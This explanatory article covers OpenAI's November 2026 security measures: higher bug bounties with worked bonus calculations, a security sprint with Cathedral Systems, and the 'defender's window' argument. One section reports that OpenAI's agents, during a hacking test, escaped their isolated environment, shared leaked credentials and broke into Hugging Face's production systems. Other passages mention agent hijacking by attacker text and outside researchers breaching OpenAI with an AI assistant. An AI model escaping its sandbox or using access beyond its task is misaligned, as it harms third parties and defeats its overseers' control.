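# OpenAI's November 2026 security measures: higher bug bounties, a partnership with Cathedral Systems and an AI-powered security sprint

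## What OpenAI announced in November 2026

Since 2023, OpenAI, the American company that makes ChatGPT, has paid outsiders who find and privately report security flaws in its products. On November 2, 2026, it raised many of those payments. It also said it was preparing an internal security sprint, a short period in which many of its staff will use its AI models to look for and fix weaknesses in the company's own systems. The sprint will include Cathedral Systems, a cybersecurity startup whose four founders used to work for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting body that Elon Musk led early in Donald Trump's second presidential term. A week before the announcement, Cathedral had made news by getting into business systems of Anthropic, a rival AI developer.

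### The two posts

OpenAI announced all this in two posts on its website, and it was far more specific about the payments than about the sprint.

In *Preparing our next security sprint to harden OpenAI*, OpenAI said that it would bring new researchers and security partners, including Cathedral, together with its own teams. Cathedral's researchers will use OpenAI's models to probe the company's defenses. Gavin Kliger, Cathedral's chief executive, also mentioned testing fixes in the post, so the firm's work seems to include repairing flaws as well as finding them. According to a wire report, webindia123's *OpenAI partners with security firms to strengthen AI-powered cyber defence* (2026), OpenAI had assigned 25% of its product engineers to an earlier sprint. It has since widened the monitoring of its most advanced models and committed $1 billion over six months to subsidize the use of its cybersecurity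 models by organizations that protect essential services. The subsidies run through Daybreak, OpenAI's program for giving approved defenders access to those models. As of November 3, OpenAI had not announced when the new sprint would begin, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026).

The other post, *Rewarding defenders with bigger bug bounties*, commits OpenAI to paying more immediately. Pogorelec (2026) describes the terms in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*. OpenAI raised the reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings, and added bonuses for well-documented reports, returning researchers and testing of newly launched features. The new ranges also apply to reports already submitted but not yet paid. For findings it paid for within the previous 30 days, OpenAI will make up the difference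 if they would have earned more under the new ranges. Researchers can hold OpenAI to these commitments more easily than to those it made for the sprint.

OpenAI said it acted because traditional defenses alone no longer suffice against attackers who use AI, a line Hale (2026) used as the headline of a report on the bounties, *Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient*. A more critical account of the company's security appeared on November 3. Reuters, as summarized by EconoTimes, cited five people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said employees had raised security concerns with senior leaders and the board before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. These people said that staff with access to the company's code could see technical details of projects they weren't working on, and that nobody regularly reviewed the security of the internal environments in which OpenAI tested models.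 OpenAI answered that it restricts access to sensitive work, that its main code repository does not hold all its code or its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and that it now regularly reviews its internal tools. The complaints concern OpenAI as it was four years ago, but they show why a company might want to search its internal systems as well as its products.

### What the headlines got wrong

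Cathedral is a separate company working with OpenAI as a partner. Wright (2026) describes it that way in *OpenAI Hires DOGE Alumni Who Hacked Into Anthropic to Strengthen Security*, although the headline could mislead readers into thinking that Kliger and the other founders had taken jobs at OpenAI. OpenAI could be said to have "hired" Cathedral as an outside contractor, but a partner firm keeps its other business. Cathedral's includes building both offensive and defensive cyber tools for the US military, according to Constantin (2026) in *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*.

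OpenAI's top base bounty, the reward before any bonus, was already $100,000 and has not changed. With bonuses, a researcher could collect up to nearly $172,000 for an exceptional critical finding. OpenAI said in the sprint post that it was "more than quadrupling" its rewards for critical findings, but that describes the average increase in the midpoint of each reward range, halfway between the least and the most that a finding of a given severity can earn. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) has rewards rising to nearly $172,000 in its summary line. Combined with OpenAI's phrase, that figure could suggest a second misreading, that the top reward used to be about $43,000.

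The sprint post included no amounts, which led to another wrong guess. Wright suggested that "quadrupling" might refer to an earlier increase in the maximum bounty from $20,000 to $100,000, which OpenAI's *Security on the Path to AGI* (2025) had announced nineteen months before. That increase was fivefold and was a separate decision.

### The basic ideas, with an example

A vulnerability, or flaw for short, is a fault in software or its configuration that lets someone do what they should not be able to do. For example, the programmers of an online furniture shop might make the site check that a visitor has logged in, but forget to make it check whose invoice the visitor is opening. Any customer could then read everyone else's invoices. An exploit is a working method of using a vulnerability, in this case perhaps a small program that collects the invoices one after another.

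Security teams commonly grade a flaw as low, medium, high or critical, depending on what it exposes. If the invoices show only order numbers, the shop might grade the flaw as low. Names and home addresses would raise the grade by a level or two. If the same missing check let a stranger open the page the manager uses to run the whole site, the flaw would be critical. Attackers can also chain exploits, using several flaws in sequence, so a flaw that looks trivial alone can be part of a serious attack.

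The shop's owners would rather have a well-meaning stranger find the missing check than a thief. They can set up a bug bounty, a standing offer to pay outsiders who find vulnerabilities and report them privately. The bounty needs a scope, which defines the systems researchers may test and the methods they may use. The shop might include its website and app, exclude the courier company that delivers the sofas, and forbid flooding the site with traffic.

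OpenAI's bug bounty has had limits of this kind from the start. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that researchers could not violate privacy, disrupt systems or destroy data. Tests involving outside companies such as Google and Stripe could only look for confidential OpenAI information, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI launches bug bounty to keep its tech secure*. The program also excluded getting a chatbot to say bad things, because OpenAI did not consider this a discrete bug that an engineer could fix. In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty for misuse of its AI products, which covers some of what the original program left out. Researchers can report, for example, that an attacker's text takes control of a user's AI agent and makes it leak private information, provided the attack works at least half the time. Getting a model to use rude language still does not qualify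 for a reward.

A researcher who opens strangers' invoices to prove that a flaw is real may be breaking the law, whatever the motive. Bounty programs address this with a safe harbor, a promise not to sue researchers who follow the rules. SiliconANGLE reported that under its 2023 terms, OpenAI withheld this protection from anyone who resorted to extortion or threats. In its general disclosure policy, OpenAI welcomes hackers "acting in good faith" and refers them to the bounty rules for details. A safe harbor binds only the company that offers it, so if a researcher also breaks into another company's systems, that company could still sue.

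Reports then go through triage, which means deciding which are valid, which are duplicates and how severe each one is before anyone starts on a repair. Under its policy on cataloguing vulnerabilities, OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. Its security team then checks whether the flaw is real and what damage it could do, and both sides keep the details confidential until a fix or a sufficient workaround is in place. OpenAI generally adds a flaw to the CVE list, the worldwide public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, only if it is in software that OpenAI distributes. A flaw on a company's own servers, like the one with the invoices, would normally not appear there, so counting public entries misses much of what OpenAI's bounty program finds.

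A red team also attacks with permission, but the company chooses a particular group and asks it to behave as a real intruder would and see how far it gets. At the furniture shop, a red team might start from the invoices and try to reach the payroll. OpenAI has used outside red teams before. According to its description at the time, it engaged the security firm SpecterOps in 2025 to run simulated attacks on its corporate, cloud and live production systems. Cathedral's part in the coming sprint looks similar, except that its researchers will have OpenAI's models to work with.

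Those models act as AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent working for the shop could read the website's code and notice the missing check. It could then start a private copy of the site, log in as two invented customers and see whether one can open the other's invoice. Reproducing a suspected flaw in a running copy is called dynamic validation, and it weeds out false alarms. The agent might then write a fix for a human to review. OpenAI's engineers used Codex, the company's coding agent, for this kind of work in the earlier sprint.

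The last idea is third-party software, which a company uses but another company makes and often hosts. The shop probably did not write its payroll system or staff chat. If one of them has a flaw, the shop's data may leak through it, but the shop cannot repair the code. It can tell the maker, limit what it stores there, or switch to another product. OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* covers flaws that OpenAI finds in vendors' software it uses. Yildirim (2026), in *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic*, reported that Cathedral's agents had reached Anthropic's internal systems through flaws in third-party business software.

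### How the measures fit together

The bounty pays people who choose for themselves what to test within its scope. They mostly see the products from the outside, as an attacker would, and they earn nothing unless they find something. At the furniture shop, such a person would report a flaw in the one invoice page they happened to try.

In the sprint, OpenAI's own staff and models search for weaknesses, and they can read the code. Once the shop's engineers know about the missing check, they can have an agent look for every other page that lacks it, including internal pages that no outside researcher could reach. Insiders tend to share the assumptions of whoever built the system, though, and OpenAI says it invited Cathedral because the firm brings different expertise and different approaches to finding weaknesses. Cathedral's researchers will work alongside the staff on a search that OpenAI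 has organized, so nobody has to wait for them to take an interest in the right page.

The results can come together at the repair stage. OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes the company's Defense Factory, a continuous process of finding and fixing flaws that grew out of the earlier sprint and in which agents do most of the routine work. Existing vulnerability reports go into the same pool of suspected flaws as the agents' findings. Pogorelec describes the bounty program as a complement to the Defense Factory, so bounty reports may go into that pool too. If they do, an outsider's report about one page could start a search for all related flaws.

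Other companies' software is harder to cover this way, since OpenAI usually cannot read its code and cannot authorize outsiders to attack it. Four days after the two posts, OpenAI announced a collaboration with another firm, Hacktron, to test the security of its systems' connections to outside services. This work is separate from the sprint with Cathedral, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

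### Timeline

- April 11, 2023: OpenAI (2023) opens its first bug bounty program, which the platform Bugcrowd manages, with rewards from $200 to $20,000.
- March 26, 2025: OpenAI raises the maximum reward to $100,000.
- November 20, 2025: OpenAI publishes its policy for entering flaws in the public CVE list.
- March 25, 2026: OpenAI adds the Safety Bug Bounty.
- July 2026: News reports reveal that Cathedral has raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion.
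- By early September 2026: OpenAI describes its earlier sprint and the Defense Factory.
- October 26, 2026: The Washington Post reports Cathedral's intrusion at Anthropic.
- November 2, 2026: OpenAI announces the higher bounties, the next sprint and the partnership with Cathedral.
- November 6, 2026: OpenAI announces its work with Hacktron.

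## Why OpenAI says conventional cyber defenses are not enough

OpenAI was making the case for measures like these well before it announced them. Hale put the sentence "Traditional cyber defenses alone are no longer sufficient" at the top of the bounty news. That sentence is a heading on OpenAI's Defense Factory page, which was online by September 3, 2026. The November sprint post gives a milder reason, which Wright quotes. OpenAI wrote that recent incidents show "how quickly threats can emerge", so companies need to keep finding and fixing weaknesses before attackers do.

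OpenAI wants to add to conventional defenses rather than replace them. In the Defense Factory, agents work with the code scanners and issue trackers that a company already has. OpenAI's complaint is mostly about delays before someone investigates a finding and then before someone takes responsibility for it. After the repair, nobody checks that the fix has reached the live system. In a technical report on an intrusion by its own models, OpenAI wrote that the fundamentals of security "remain as vital as ever", by which it meant giving each account only the access it needs, separating systems from one another and checking identities strictly.

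### The defender's window

OpenAI argues that people who investigate, assign and repair flaws by hand can't keep up with attackers who use AI agents. An agent can work on a target for a long time, remember what it learned in earlier sessions and chain exploits that look minor individually. An attacker can run many agents at once. Attackers also don't need an account with a leading AI company, because open-weight models, which their developers can't switch off, are becoming good enough for this work.

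OpenAI says defenders have two advantages. They can give their agents the source code, which intruders usually lack. They can also use frontier models, the most capable models, before open-weight models catch up. OpenAI calls this head start the defender's window.

Suppose open-weight models trail the frontier by six months. If the best models can first find a flaw in January, open-weight models will be able to find it in July. A company that fixes the flaw by May is safe from attackers who rely on open-weight models, while one that takes until September is exposed for two months. Much of the argument therefore depends on whether the lag is longer than the time defenders need to find and fix flaws.

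If frontier models keep improving, defenders will continue to have better models than these attackers, but defenders are running out of time to fix the old flaws that today's models can already find. In *The Defender’s Window*, an essay from the summer of 2026, OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman is optimistic about the long run. He expects AI to write far more secure code and to prove mathematically that some software is safe, which could favor defenders.

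### OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face

The best evidence that fleets of agents can chain exploits comes from an accident at OpenAI. In July 2026, the company was measuring several models' hacking ability with some safeguards turned off. In the test, ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. Some of the tasks may have had no solution, and the agents went looking for answers elsewhere. According to OpenAI's technical report, they escaped their isolated environment on July 8 through a flaw in a service that supplied their software packages. They then guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have what they needed.

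On July 10, an agent found 14 Hugging Face login credentials in a public dataset and posted them on a message board that the agents had improvised inside OpenAI's package service. Between July 11 and 13, agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws to enter Hugging Face's production systems. They ran code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine, obtained working credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. eSecurity Planet's *Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* reported that the agents took roughly 17,600 actions in total over five days and also used four accounts on other services.

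Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported that the company had found no tampering with public models or datasets and had verified that its published software was clean. Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached partner or customer data. OpenAI's own customer data was unaffected, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), but the agents had gained administrator control of one of the company's research clusters by July 19.

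This strongly supports what OpenAI says about chaining and fleets. Once one agent found a credential or a way in, others could use it, and some agents began to specialize. They also interfered with each other. One wrote on the message board that other agents' output was blocking its queue and that they had ignored its requests to pause.

The case offers less evidence about ordinary criminals. An unreleased OpenAI research model did most of the work in the incident, and the agents used extremely large amounts of reasoning, which an outside attacker would have to pay for. OpenAI's report treats attacks by similar groups of agents as a credible near-term threat, but this is a forecast.

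Slow human response was also only part of the problem. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alarm on June 27, and staff traced the activity to the test, but the on-call team advised that the test need not stop. On July 5, responders discovered that someone or something had gained administrator control of the package service. They cleaned it up, and testing resumed two days later. An alarm on July 19 finally led OpenAI to the truth. In the first hours of July 20, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created and disabled 311 repositories that served as the message board. People could act quickly once they understood the activity, and the more serious failure was that nobody had understood it in June.

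Some conventional precautions would also have helped. OpenAI had given many separate test runs the same credential for the package service. The agents also used an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud company, had left open, which let anyone on the internet run code on it. They did not compromise Modal's own platform, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

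Hugging Face's experience as the victim supports OpenAI's advice to use AI in defense. An AI system that sorts security alerts flagged the intrusion, and AI agents then went through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours, a job that Hugging Face said would usually take days.

### Hacktron's break-in at OpenAI

Four days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, three outside researchers broke into OpenAI. They were in India, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*, and worked for Hacktron, a small firm that OpenAI later engaged, separately from Cathedral, to test its connections to outside services. News reports of the break-in appeared in September, when Hacktron published its account. A passage from that account in Slashdot's *Gemini Breached Three Outside Systems, and Claude-Using Researchers Breached OpenAI* (2026) dates the break-in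 to July 25.

The researchers chained two critical flaws and took over several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts. Jungco (2026), in *Claude Opus 5 Helped Researchers Breach OpenAI in 72 Hours*, reported that one flaw was in a forum and the other in OpenAI's single sign-on, which lets a person use one login for many services. Hacktron said it gained access to an OpenAI code repository less than 72 hours after its first discovery. CBS News' *AI security experts say they used Claude to hack ChatGPT* described what the researchers obtained more modestly, as key data on where OpenAI stored and managed its source code. The work was part of a bug-hunting program, as Rao (2026) noted in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*, and OpenAI paid the researchers for their report.

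The case shows how much a small team with an AI assistant can do against a company that had every reason to expect an attack. It provides little evidence about fleets of autonomous AIs, because the attackers were people.

It also exposes a gap in the defender's window argument. Hacktron used Claude Opus 5, a commercial model from Anthropic, so it didn't have to wait for an open-weight model to catch up. A company that sells access to a model can refuse dangerous requests and close accounts, but only if it recognizes the misuse. Where attackers can get past these controls, or pass as honest researchers, defenders have almost no lead in models.

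OpenAI had argued earlier that "even capable mid-tier systems" could give attackers a meaningful advantage, according to Help Net Security's *Time to keep up with AI-driven attacks is narrowing, OpenAI says*. That makes better defenses more urgent and weakens the idea that defenders are safe until open-weight models reach the frontier.

### How far behind open-weight models are

Brockman said the cyber abilities of recent open-weight models were "only a few months behind the frontier" and expected another strong open-weight model at the end of August. Neither the essay nor the Defense Factory page gives test results for this estimate. The page illustrates the window with curves of capability over time.

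In April, Wendi Whitmore of the security company Palo Alto Networks predicted an even shorter gap. She warned that abilities like those of the newest restricted models would leak or appear in open models within weeks, according to Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Readies Rollout of New Cyber Model as Industry Shifts to Defense* (2026). Brockman's later estimate suggests that she was somewhat too pessimistic. In the same report, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, raised a problem that doesn't depend on the gap's length. He said that finding flaws in old code is a basic ability of modern language models, and that developers can't easily make a model unlearn it.

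When Hugging Face staff tried to analyze the July intrusion with leading commercial models, the safeguards blocked them because the models could not distinguish people investigating an attack from people carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines, and completed the analysis. This one case suggests that open-weight models can already handle demanding security work, although analyzing an attack is not the same as mounting one.

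It also means that defenders don't automatically have the better model. When Hugging Face most needed frontier AI, it had to use the kind of model that OpenAI expects attackers to use. Simon Willison, an independent software developer who writes about AI, called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models is hurting efforts to secure software. OpenAI's remedy is to approve defenders in advance, which gives no head start to companies that haven't applied or are still waiting for an answer. Brockman advised companies to apply before they have an incident to investigate.

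### The PHP flaws and the time repairs take

Even urgent repairs can take time. In October, governments and other organizations took sites offline while they installed a fix for two flaws in PHP, the open-source programming language behind roughly 70% of websites, Wright reported. Wright also credited an OpenAI model with discovering the flaws, which slightly overstates its role. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the security firm Calif found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, while another firm, Wiz, independently found both.

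When two teams find the same flaw independently, attackers may well find it too. OpenAI said it was already working on several other significant flaws and expected such findings to increase sharply in the coming months.

The response to the PHP flaws took two months. If open-weight models are only a few months behind, a single pair of flaws used up much of the time defenders have, not counting the time website owners need to install the fix. PHP's defenders also lack one of the two advantages that OpenAI says defenders have, because PHP's source code is public and attackers can give it to their agents just as easily.

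OpenAI drew on the experience to propose a five-stage plan for critical flaws in widely used software:

1. The software's maintainers, with researchers and technical partners, confirm the flaw and build a fix. They also use frontier models to look for ways around the fix and for related flaws.
2. Organizations that protect many others get a head start. A hosting company might test a temporary protection, for example.
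3. Responders bring in governments. For PHP these included the White House and CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency.
4. Once the fix and the publication plan are settled, the maintainers tell more distributors and operators.
5. After the fix is public, responders publish guidance and help people install it.

The maintainers have the final say on who hears about a flaw early. They are to consider how well an organization can protect others, how much time it needs and whether it can keep the flaw secret, since even a few details may help an attacker find it. A public fix can also reveal the flaw, so the plan calls for revisiting the timetable if that happens or if someone starts exploiting the flaw.

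The plan is sensible, but most of its stages depend on people informing and trusting each other. AI can speed up the first stage considerably, but it is less clear how AI would help a ministry decide to take its website down or a small business notice that it runs an old version of PHP. OpenAI has asked for advice on how to fix versions that no longer receive security updates. It has also described a future in which continuous scanning of the whole internet leads to either alerts for the owners of vulnerable sites or automatic repairs. Letting someone else's software change your website would raise legal and practical problems.

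### Twice as many flaws, the same share exploited

The share of known flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, even as the number of recorded flaws has surged. Clubic, a French technology site, reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) that more than 100,000 vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than double the total for all of 2025. VulnCheck, a security firm that tracks which flaws attackers use, attributes most of the surge to AI. If AI were already making attackers much more effective, one might expect the exploited share to have grown too.

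This is good evidence that not every new discovery leads to an attack. The people who found most of the additional flaws seem to have reported them, and nobody is known to have used those flaws for harm. A company that treated all 100,000 as emergencies would waste most of its effort.

At a rate of 1.4%, attackers would have exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with perhaps 700 the year before. Security teams' workload depends on the number of dangerous flaws, not the percentage, and they have to find them among twice as many recorded flaws. This supports OpenAI's complaint about slow sorting and repair, but it doesn't show that attackers have become more efficient.

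The statistics also leave out much of what worries OpenAI. Public catalogues usually wouldn't include a weakness like the one Hacktron used in OpenAI's login system, a forgotten password, or an account with too much access. The figures can't include attacks that nobody has noticed.

### OpenAI's interest in the argument

OpenAI sells what it recommends, so a security manager who accepts its argument is a likely buyer. At the end of the Defense Factory page, the company tells readers to apply for Daybreak and use its Codex Security plugin, and it refers existing customers to their account team. Brockman was fairly open about this commercial interest, writing that companies could choose among plenty of competitors and that getting a capable tool to defenders quickly mattered more than which tool they chose.

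Besides the subsidies it offers through Daybreak, OpenAI lists $17 million in free API credits, which pay for use of its models. The credits can be generous and also bring in future customers. OpenAI also runs a program with the security firm Trail of Bits to help maintainers of open-source software check findings and test fixes.

In August, OpenAI warned in an open letter, *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, that "status quo security won't be enough" and that AI-enabled attacks would become far more widespread within months. Rival AI developers and many companies that sell security products signed it. Their agreement shows that the worry extends well beyond OpenAI, but it is limited evidence that the warning is right, because most of the signers would profit if customers shared the worry.

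Hugging Face is a more useful source because it had just been attacked and concluded for itself that defenders need AI to keep pace. Its advice to keep a model ready on one's own machines fits its business of hosting open models, but it differs from OpenAI's preferred solution. A reader can therefore accept that defenders need AI without accepting that they should rent it from OpenAI.

### What the argument leaves out

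The defender's window argument is about outsiders who find flaws in a company's code, but AI developers also face other kinds of danger.

Third-party software, which Cathedral used to get into Anthropic's business systems, is one of them, because a customer's agents usually can't read or repair its code. Alex Stamos, chief information security officer of the AI company Cognition, said that outside applications connected to a company's systems are a problem everywhere, and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. The source is 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on the Washington Post.

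The same report mentions a threat that involves no software flaw. In October, the FBI arrested an OpenAI employee, whom it accuses of installing a recording device in a meeting room used by executives. A court may find the accusation wrong, but if someone did plant a recorder, scanning code would not have found it. Employees already have passes and passwords, so they may not need to exploit a flaw. Protecting against them depends on older measures, such as limiting what each person can see, recording who opens what and checking rooms.

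OpenAI's own models can be insiders in much the same way. The most capable attacker in the Hugging Face case was a frontier model running on OpenAI's computers, with access that OpenAI had given it. Staying ahead of open-weight models would not have prevented that intrusion, and building stronger models without better controls could make a future one worse. OpenAI has responded with stricter isolation for its test environments, tighter limits on internet access and closer monitoring of its models' reasoning. These measures protect other companies from OpenAI's agents and also protect OpenAI from intruders.

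## How the new bug bounty rewards are calculated

OpenAI now sets a base bounty according to the severity of the flaw, then multiplies it by up to three bonuses: one for a good report, one for the researcher's record with the program, and one for testing something OpenAI has just launched. For example, a researcher who found that a new ChatGPT feature let any user open other people's uploaded files could qualify for the third bonus.

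### From report to base bounty

A researcher submits a report through Bugcrowd, and triage begins. Bug bounties usually pay only the first person to report an in-scope flaw.

Some serious weaknesses do not qualify for a reward. In 2023, the rules excluded attacks that used stolen or leaked credentials, as well as social engineering, which means tricking people into giving access, TechTarget reported. A researcher who opened files with a password that an employee had posted online would have earned nothing. Intruders often use such passwords, and OpenAI's own agents used leaked credentials to get into Hugging Face.

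The missing check in our example is a flaw in the product itself, so it would qualify. OpenAI sets the base bounty using four severity levels (medium, high, critical and exceptional), according to Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità*. If the flaw revealed only file names, OpenAI might rate it as medium. Since it exposes the contents of everyone's files, it could be rated critical.

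A critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base bounty of up to $30,000, Pogorelec reported. The core products include ChatGPT, Codex and the API Platform, which other companies use to build OpenAI's models into their own software. The $30,000 is the top of a range, so OpenAI can pay less for a critical flaw.

For an exceptional critical finding, the base reward can reach $100,000. Being classed as exceptional can add up to $70,000 before any bonus, and OpenAI has a lot of discretion over which findings qualify. When OpenAI introduced the $100,000 maximum in 2025, it reserved that amount for "exceptional and differentiated critical findings", which is hardly more precise.

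Punto Informatico suggests a flaw that lets an attacker read users' messages as an example of an exceptional flaw, but also reports that OpenAI had paid a group called Parameter Labs only $5,000 for a flaw that made private chats readable. The two flaws could differ greatly in how many people they expose and how easily an attacker could use them, so researchers can't predict a reward just from the kind of data at risk.

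### The three bonuses

Let's say OpenAI rates the file flaw as critical and sets the base at the full $30,000.

The first bonus depends on how well the researcher writes the report. OpenAI wants a reliable proof of concept, a harmless demonstration that the flaw can be exploited. Here it might be a short script that creates two accounts, uploads a file from one and opens it from the other. According to Pogorelec, OpenAI says such a demonstration helps engineers develop a fix because it isolates the bug and shows when an attacker can exploit it and what damage results. In Punto Informatico's example, a high-quality report multiplies the base by 1.15.

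The campaign bonus depends on timing. OpenAI will run short campaigns, each with its own pool of bonus money, for people who test newly launched features. In the same example, the bonus multiplies the reward by 1.30, twice as large an increase as the one for a good report, though other campaigns could offer more or less. If the researcher finds the file flaw a week after the campaign ends, they don't get the bonus, even though the flaw is just as dangerous.

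OpenAI ran a similar promotion when it raised its maximum reward in March 2025, offering extra money for certain flaws until April 30, according to Neowin's *OpenAI has just increased its bug bounty rewards five-fold to $100,000*. That promotion covered access control, the checks that decide who may see or do what, and applied to the three most severe of Bugcrowd's five priority levels. Our file flaw would have fitted it well. The new campaigns focus on recent features, which directs researchers to code that few outsiders have had time to examine.

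The loyalty bonus depends on the researcher's history with the program. There are five tiers, with larger bonuses at the higher ones. OpenAI calls the top tier "31337 (eleet)", after an old hacker spelling of "elite". The size of its bonus follows from the $171,925 total in Punto Informatico's example, which starts from a base of $100,000:

- $100,000 × 1.30 for the campaign = $130,000
- $130,000 × 1.15 for report quality = $149,500
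- $171,925 ÷ $149,500 = 1.15 for the top loyalty tier

The last division comes out exactly, so 1.15 is almost certainly the right figure. The exact result also confirms that OpenAI multiplies the bonuses rather than adding them. Adding bonuses of 30%, 15% and 15% would bring the reward to $160,000. The other $11,925 comes from applying each later bonus to the already increased amount.

The three bonuses together multiply the base by 1.71925, so the top base bounty of $100,000 can reach the nearly $172,000 that OpenAI advertises. The table below applies the same multipliers to $30,000, the largest base for an ordinary critical flaw. The $30,000 column is an illustration and assumes that the bonuses work the same way at both levels.

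| Bonuses earned | Combined factor | On a $30,000 base | On a $100,000 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | $30,000 | $100,000 |
| Report quality | 1.15 | $34,500 | $115,000 |
| Report quality and campaign | 1.495 | $44,850 | $149,500 |
| Report quality, campaign and top loyalty tier | 1.71925 | $51,577.50 | $171,925 |

If the researcher who found the file flaw is new to the program and gets no loyalty bonus, they would earn $44,850 for a good report during a campaign. A veteran in the top tier would earn $51,577.50 for the same work. The difference of nearly $7,000 gives people who know OpenAI's products well a reason to keep testing them, but it would hardly discourage a newcomer from reporting a critical flaw.

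The severity rating affects the reward far more than the bonuses do. The maximum reward for an ordinary critical finding with all three bonuses is only about half the maximum for an exceptional one with none. A researcher disputing a payment should probably start with the rating.

Some researchers also care about recognition, because it helps them find work. If the person who reported a flaw asks for credit, OpenAI names them, or uses their alias, in any advisory it publishes about the flaw. This is less useful to the person who found the file flaw, because OpenAI seldom publishes advisories about flaws on its own servers.

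### What more than quadrupled

OpenAI raised the midpoints of its reward ranges for medium, high and critical findings. The midpoints more than quadrupled on average, but individual rewards may not have.

For example, suppose the furniture shop from earlier used to pay $100 to $300 for a medium flaw and now pays $400 to $1,200. The midpoint has risen from $200 to $800, and a flaw at any given point in the range earns four times as much as before. If the shop had instead chosen a new range of $700 to $900, the midpoint would still be $800, but the maximum reward would only have tripled, while the minimum would have risen sevenfold.

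Averaging can also hide differences between severity levels. If the shop doubled its midpoint for critical flaws, quadrupled the one for high and multiplied the one for medium by six, it could truthfully say that its midpoints had quadrupled on average. OpenAI said in the sprint post that rewards for critical findings had more than quadrupled, so its increases were probably less uneven than the shop's.

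The 2023 rates allow a rough check of OpenAI's description. According to TechTarget, OpenAI paid between $200 and $6,500 for an individual flaw in 2023, depending on severity and impact, with a maximum of $20,000. OpenAI may have changed its ordinary rates since then, but if $6,500 was still the usual limit for a critical flaw in October 2026, the new limit of $30,000 is about 4.6 times as high. This fits the description, though it compares the tops of the ranges rather than the midpoints.

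### How the rewards have grown since 2023

In March 2025, OpenAI raised the maximum reward from $20,000 to $100,000 for exceptional findings, which very few researchers were likely to make. It announced no general increase in other rewards. If the ordinary rates did not change, an exceptional finding could then earn about 15 times as much as the best ordinary one.

The latest increase keeps the top base reward at $100,000 but raises the ranges below it. An exceptional finding can now earn a little over three times as much as the best ordinary critical one, and an ordinary critical flaw can earn more than OpenAI's 2023 maximum for an exceptional discovery. This is much better for researchers who regularly find serious flaws but can't count on finding an exceptional one.

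| Date | Ordinary findings | Exceptional findings |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | $200 to $6,500 | Up to $20,000 |
| March 2025 | No general increase announced | Up to $100,000 |
| November 2026 | Base of up to $30,000 for a critical flaw in a core product | Base of up to $100,000, or nearly $172,000 with bonuses |

In November, OpenAI did not announce higher rewards for low-severity findings. Someone who reports many of them may therefore earn no more than before. This seems sensible because each report takes time to triage.

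### Reports that researchers had already sent

OpenAI has been fairly generous to people who reported flaws just before it raised its bug bounties.

The new ranges apply to every report still unpaid on November 2, regardless of when it was submitted. The OpenAI promise that Pogorelec quotes covers only the ranges, so it leaves unclear whether older reports can also earn the new quality bonus. Researchers who submitted reports before the bonus was announced could not have known that a more careful demonstration would earn them more.

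For bounties awarded in the 30 days before the announcement, OpenAI pays only the difference between the old reward and the new one. If it paid a researcher $5,000 on October 20 for a flaw that would now have a base reward of $20,000, it owes the researcher another $15,000. The calculation includes loyalty awards, so a researcher in the top tier, whose new total would be $23,000, would be due $18,000. (These amounts are invented too, except for the loyalty multiplier.) The quality and campaign bonuses don't seem to count towards the difference.

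The rate depends on the date of the award rather than the date of the report, so two researchers who reported equally serious flaws on the same day in August could receive different amounts. If OpenAI dealt with one report quickly and paid in September, that researcher gets nothing more. The other, whose report waited until November, gets the new rate. Any cutoff is unfair to somebody, but the 30-day rule at least protects researchers who missed the increase by a few days.

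The rule may also encourage researchers to report flaws promptly before future increases. A researcher who suspects that rewards will soon rise has a reason to keep a flaw secret for a few weeks, and someone else could find and exploit it in that time. Researchers who saw OpenAI top up recent awards this time have less reason to wait, though OpenAI has not promised to do so again.

### The Safety Bug Bounty

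The November increase applies to OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty. The Safety Bug Bounty, which opened in March 2026, is a separate program for problems that could cause real harm but don't count as security vulnerabilities. It pays up to $7,500, at OpenAI's discretion, according to SecurityWeek.

Before this program, people had no obvious way to get paid for such findings. In 2023, OpenAI asked people to report problems with its models' behavior on a separate form, because investigating them took a lot of specialist research, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws*.

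OpenAI lists three main kinds of problem that the safety program accepts:

- **AI agents that do harm.** Besides attacks that take over somebody's agent, this covers forbidden actions that an agent carries out on OpenAI's website on a large scale. For harmful actions that OpenAI hasn't listed, the researcher has to show that the harm is plausible and material.
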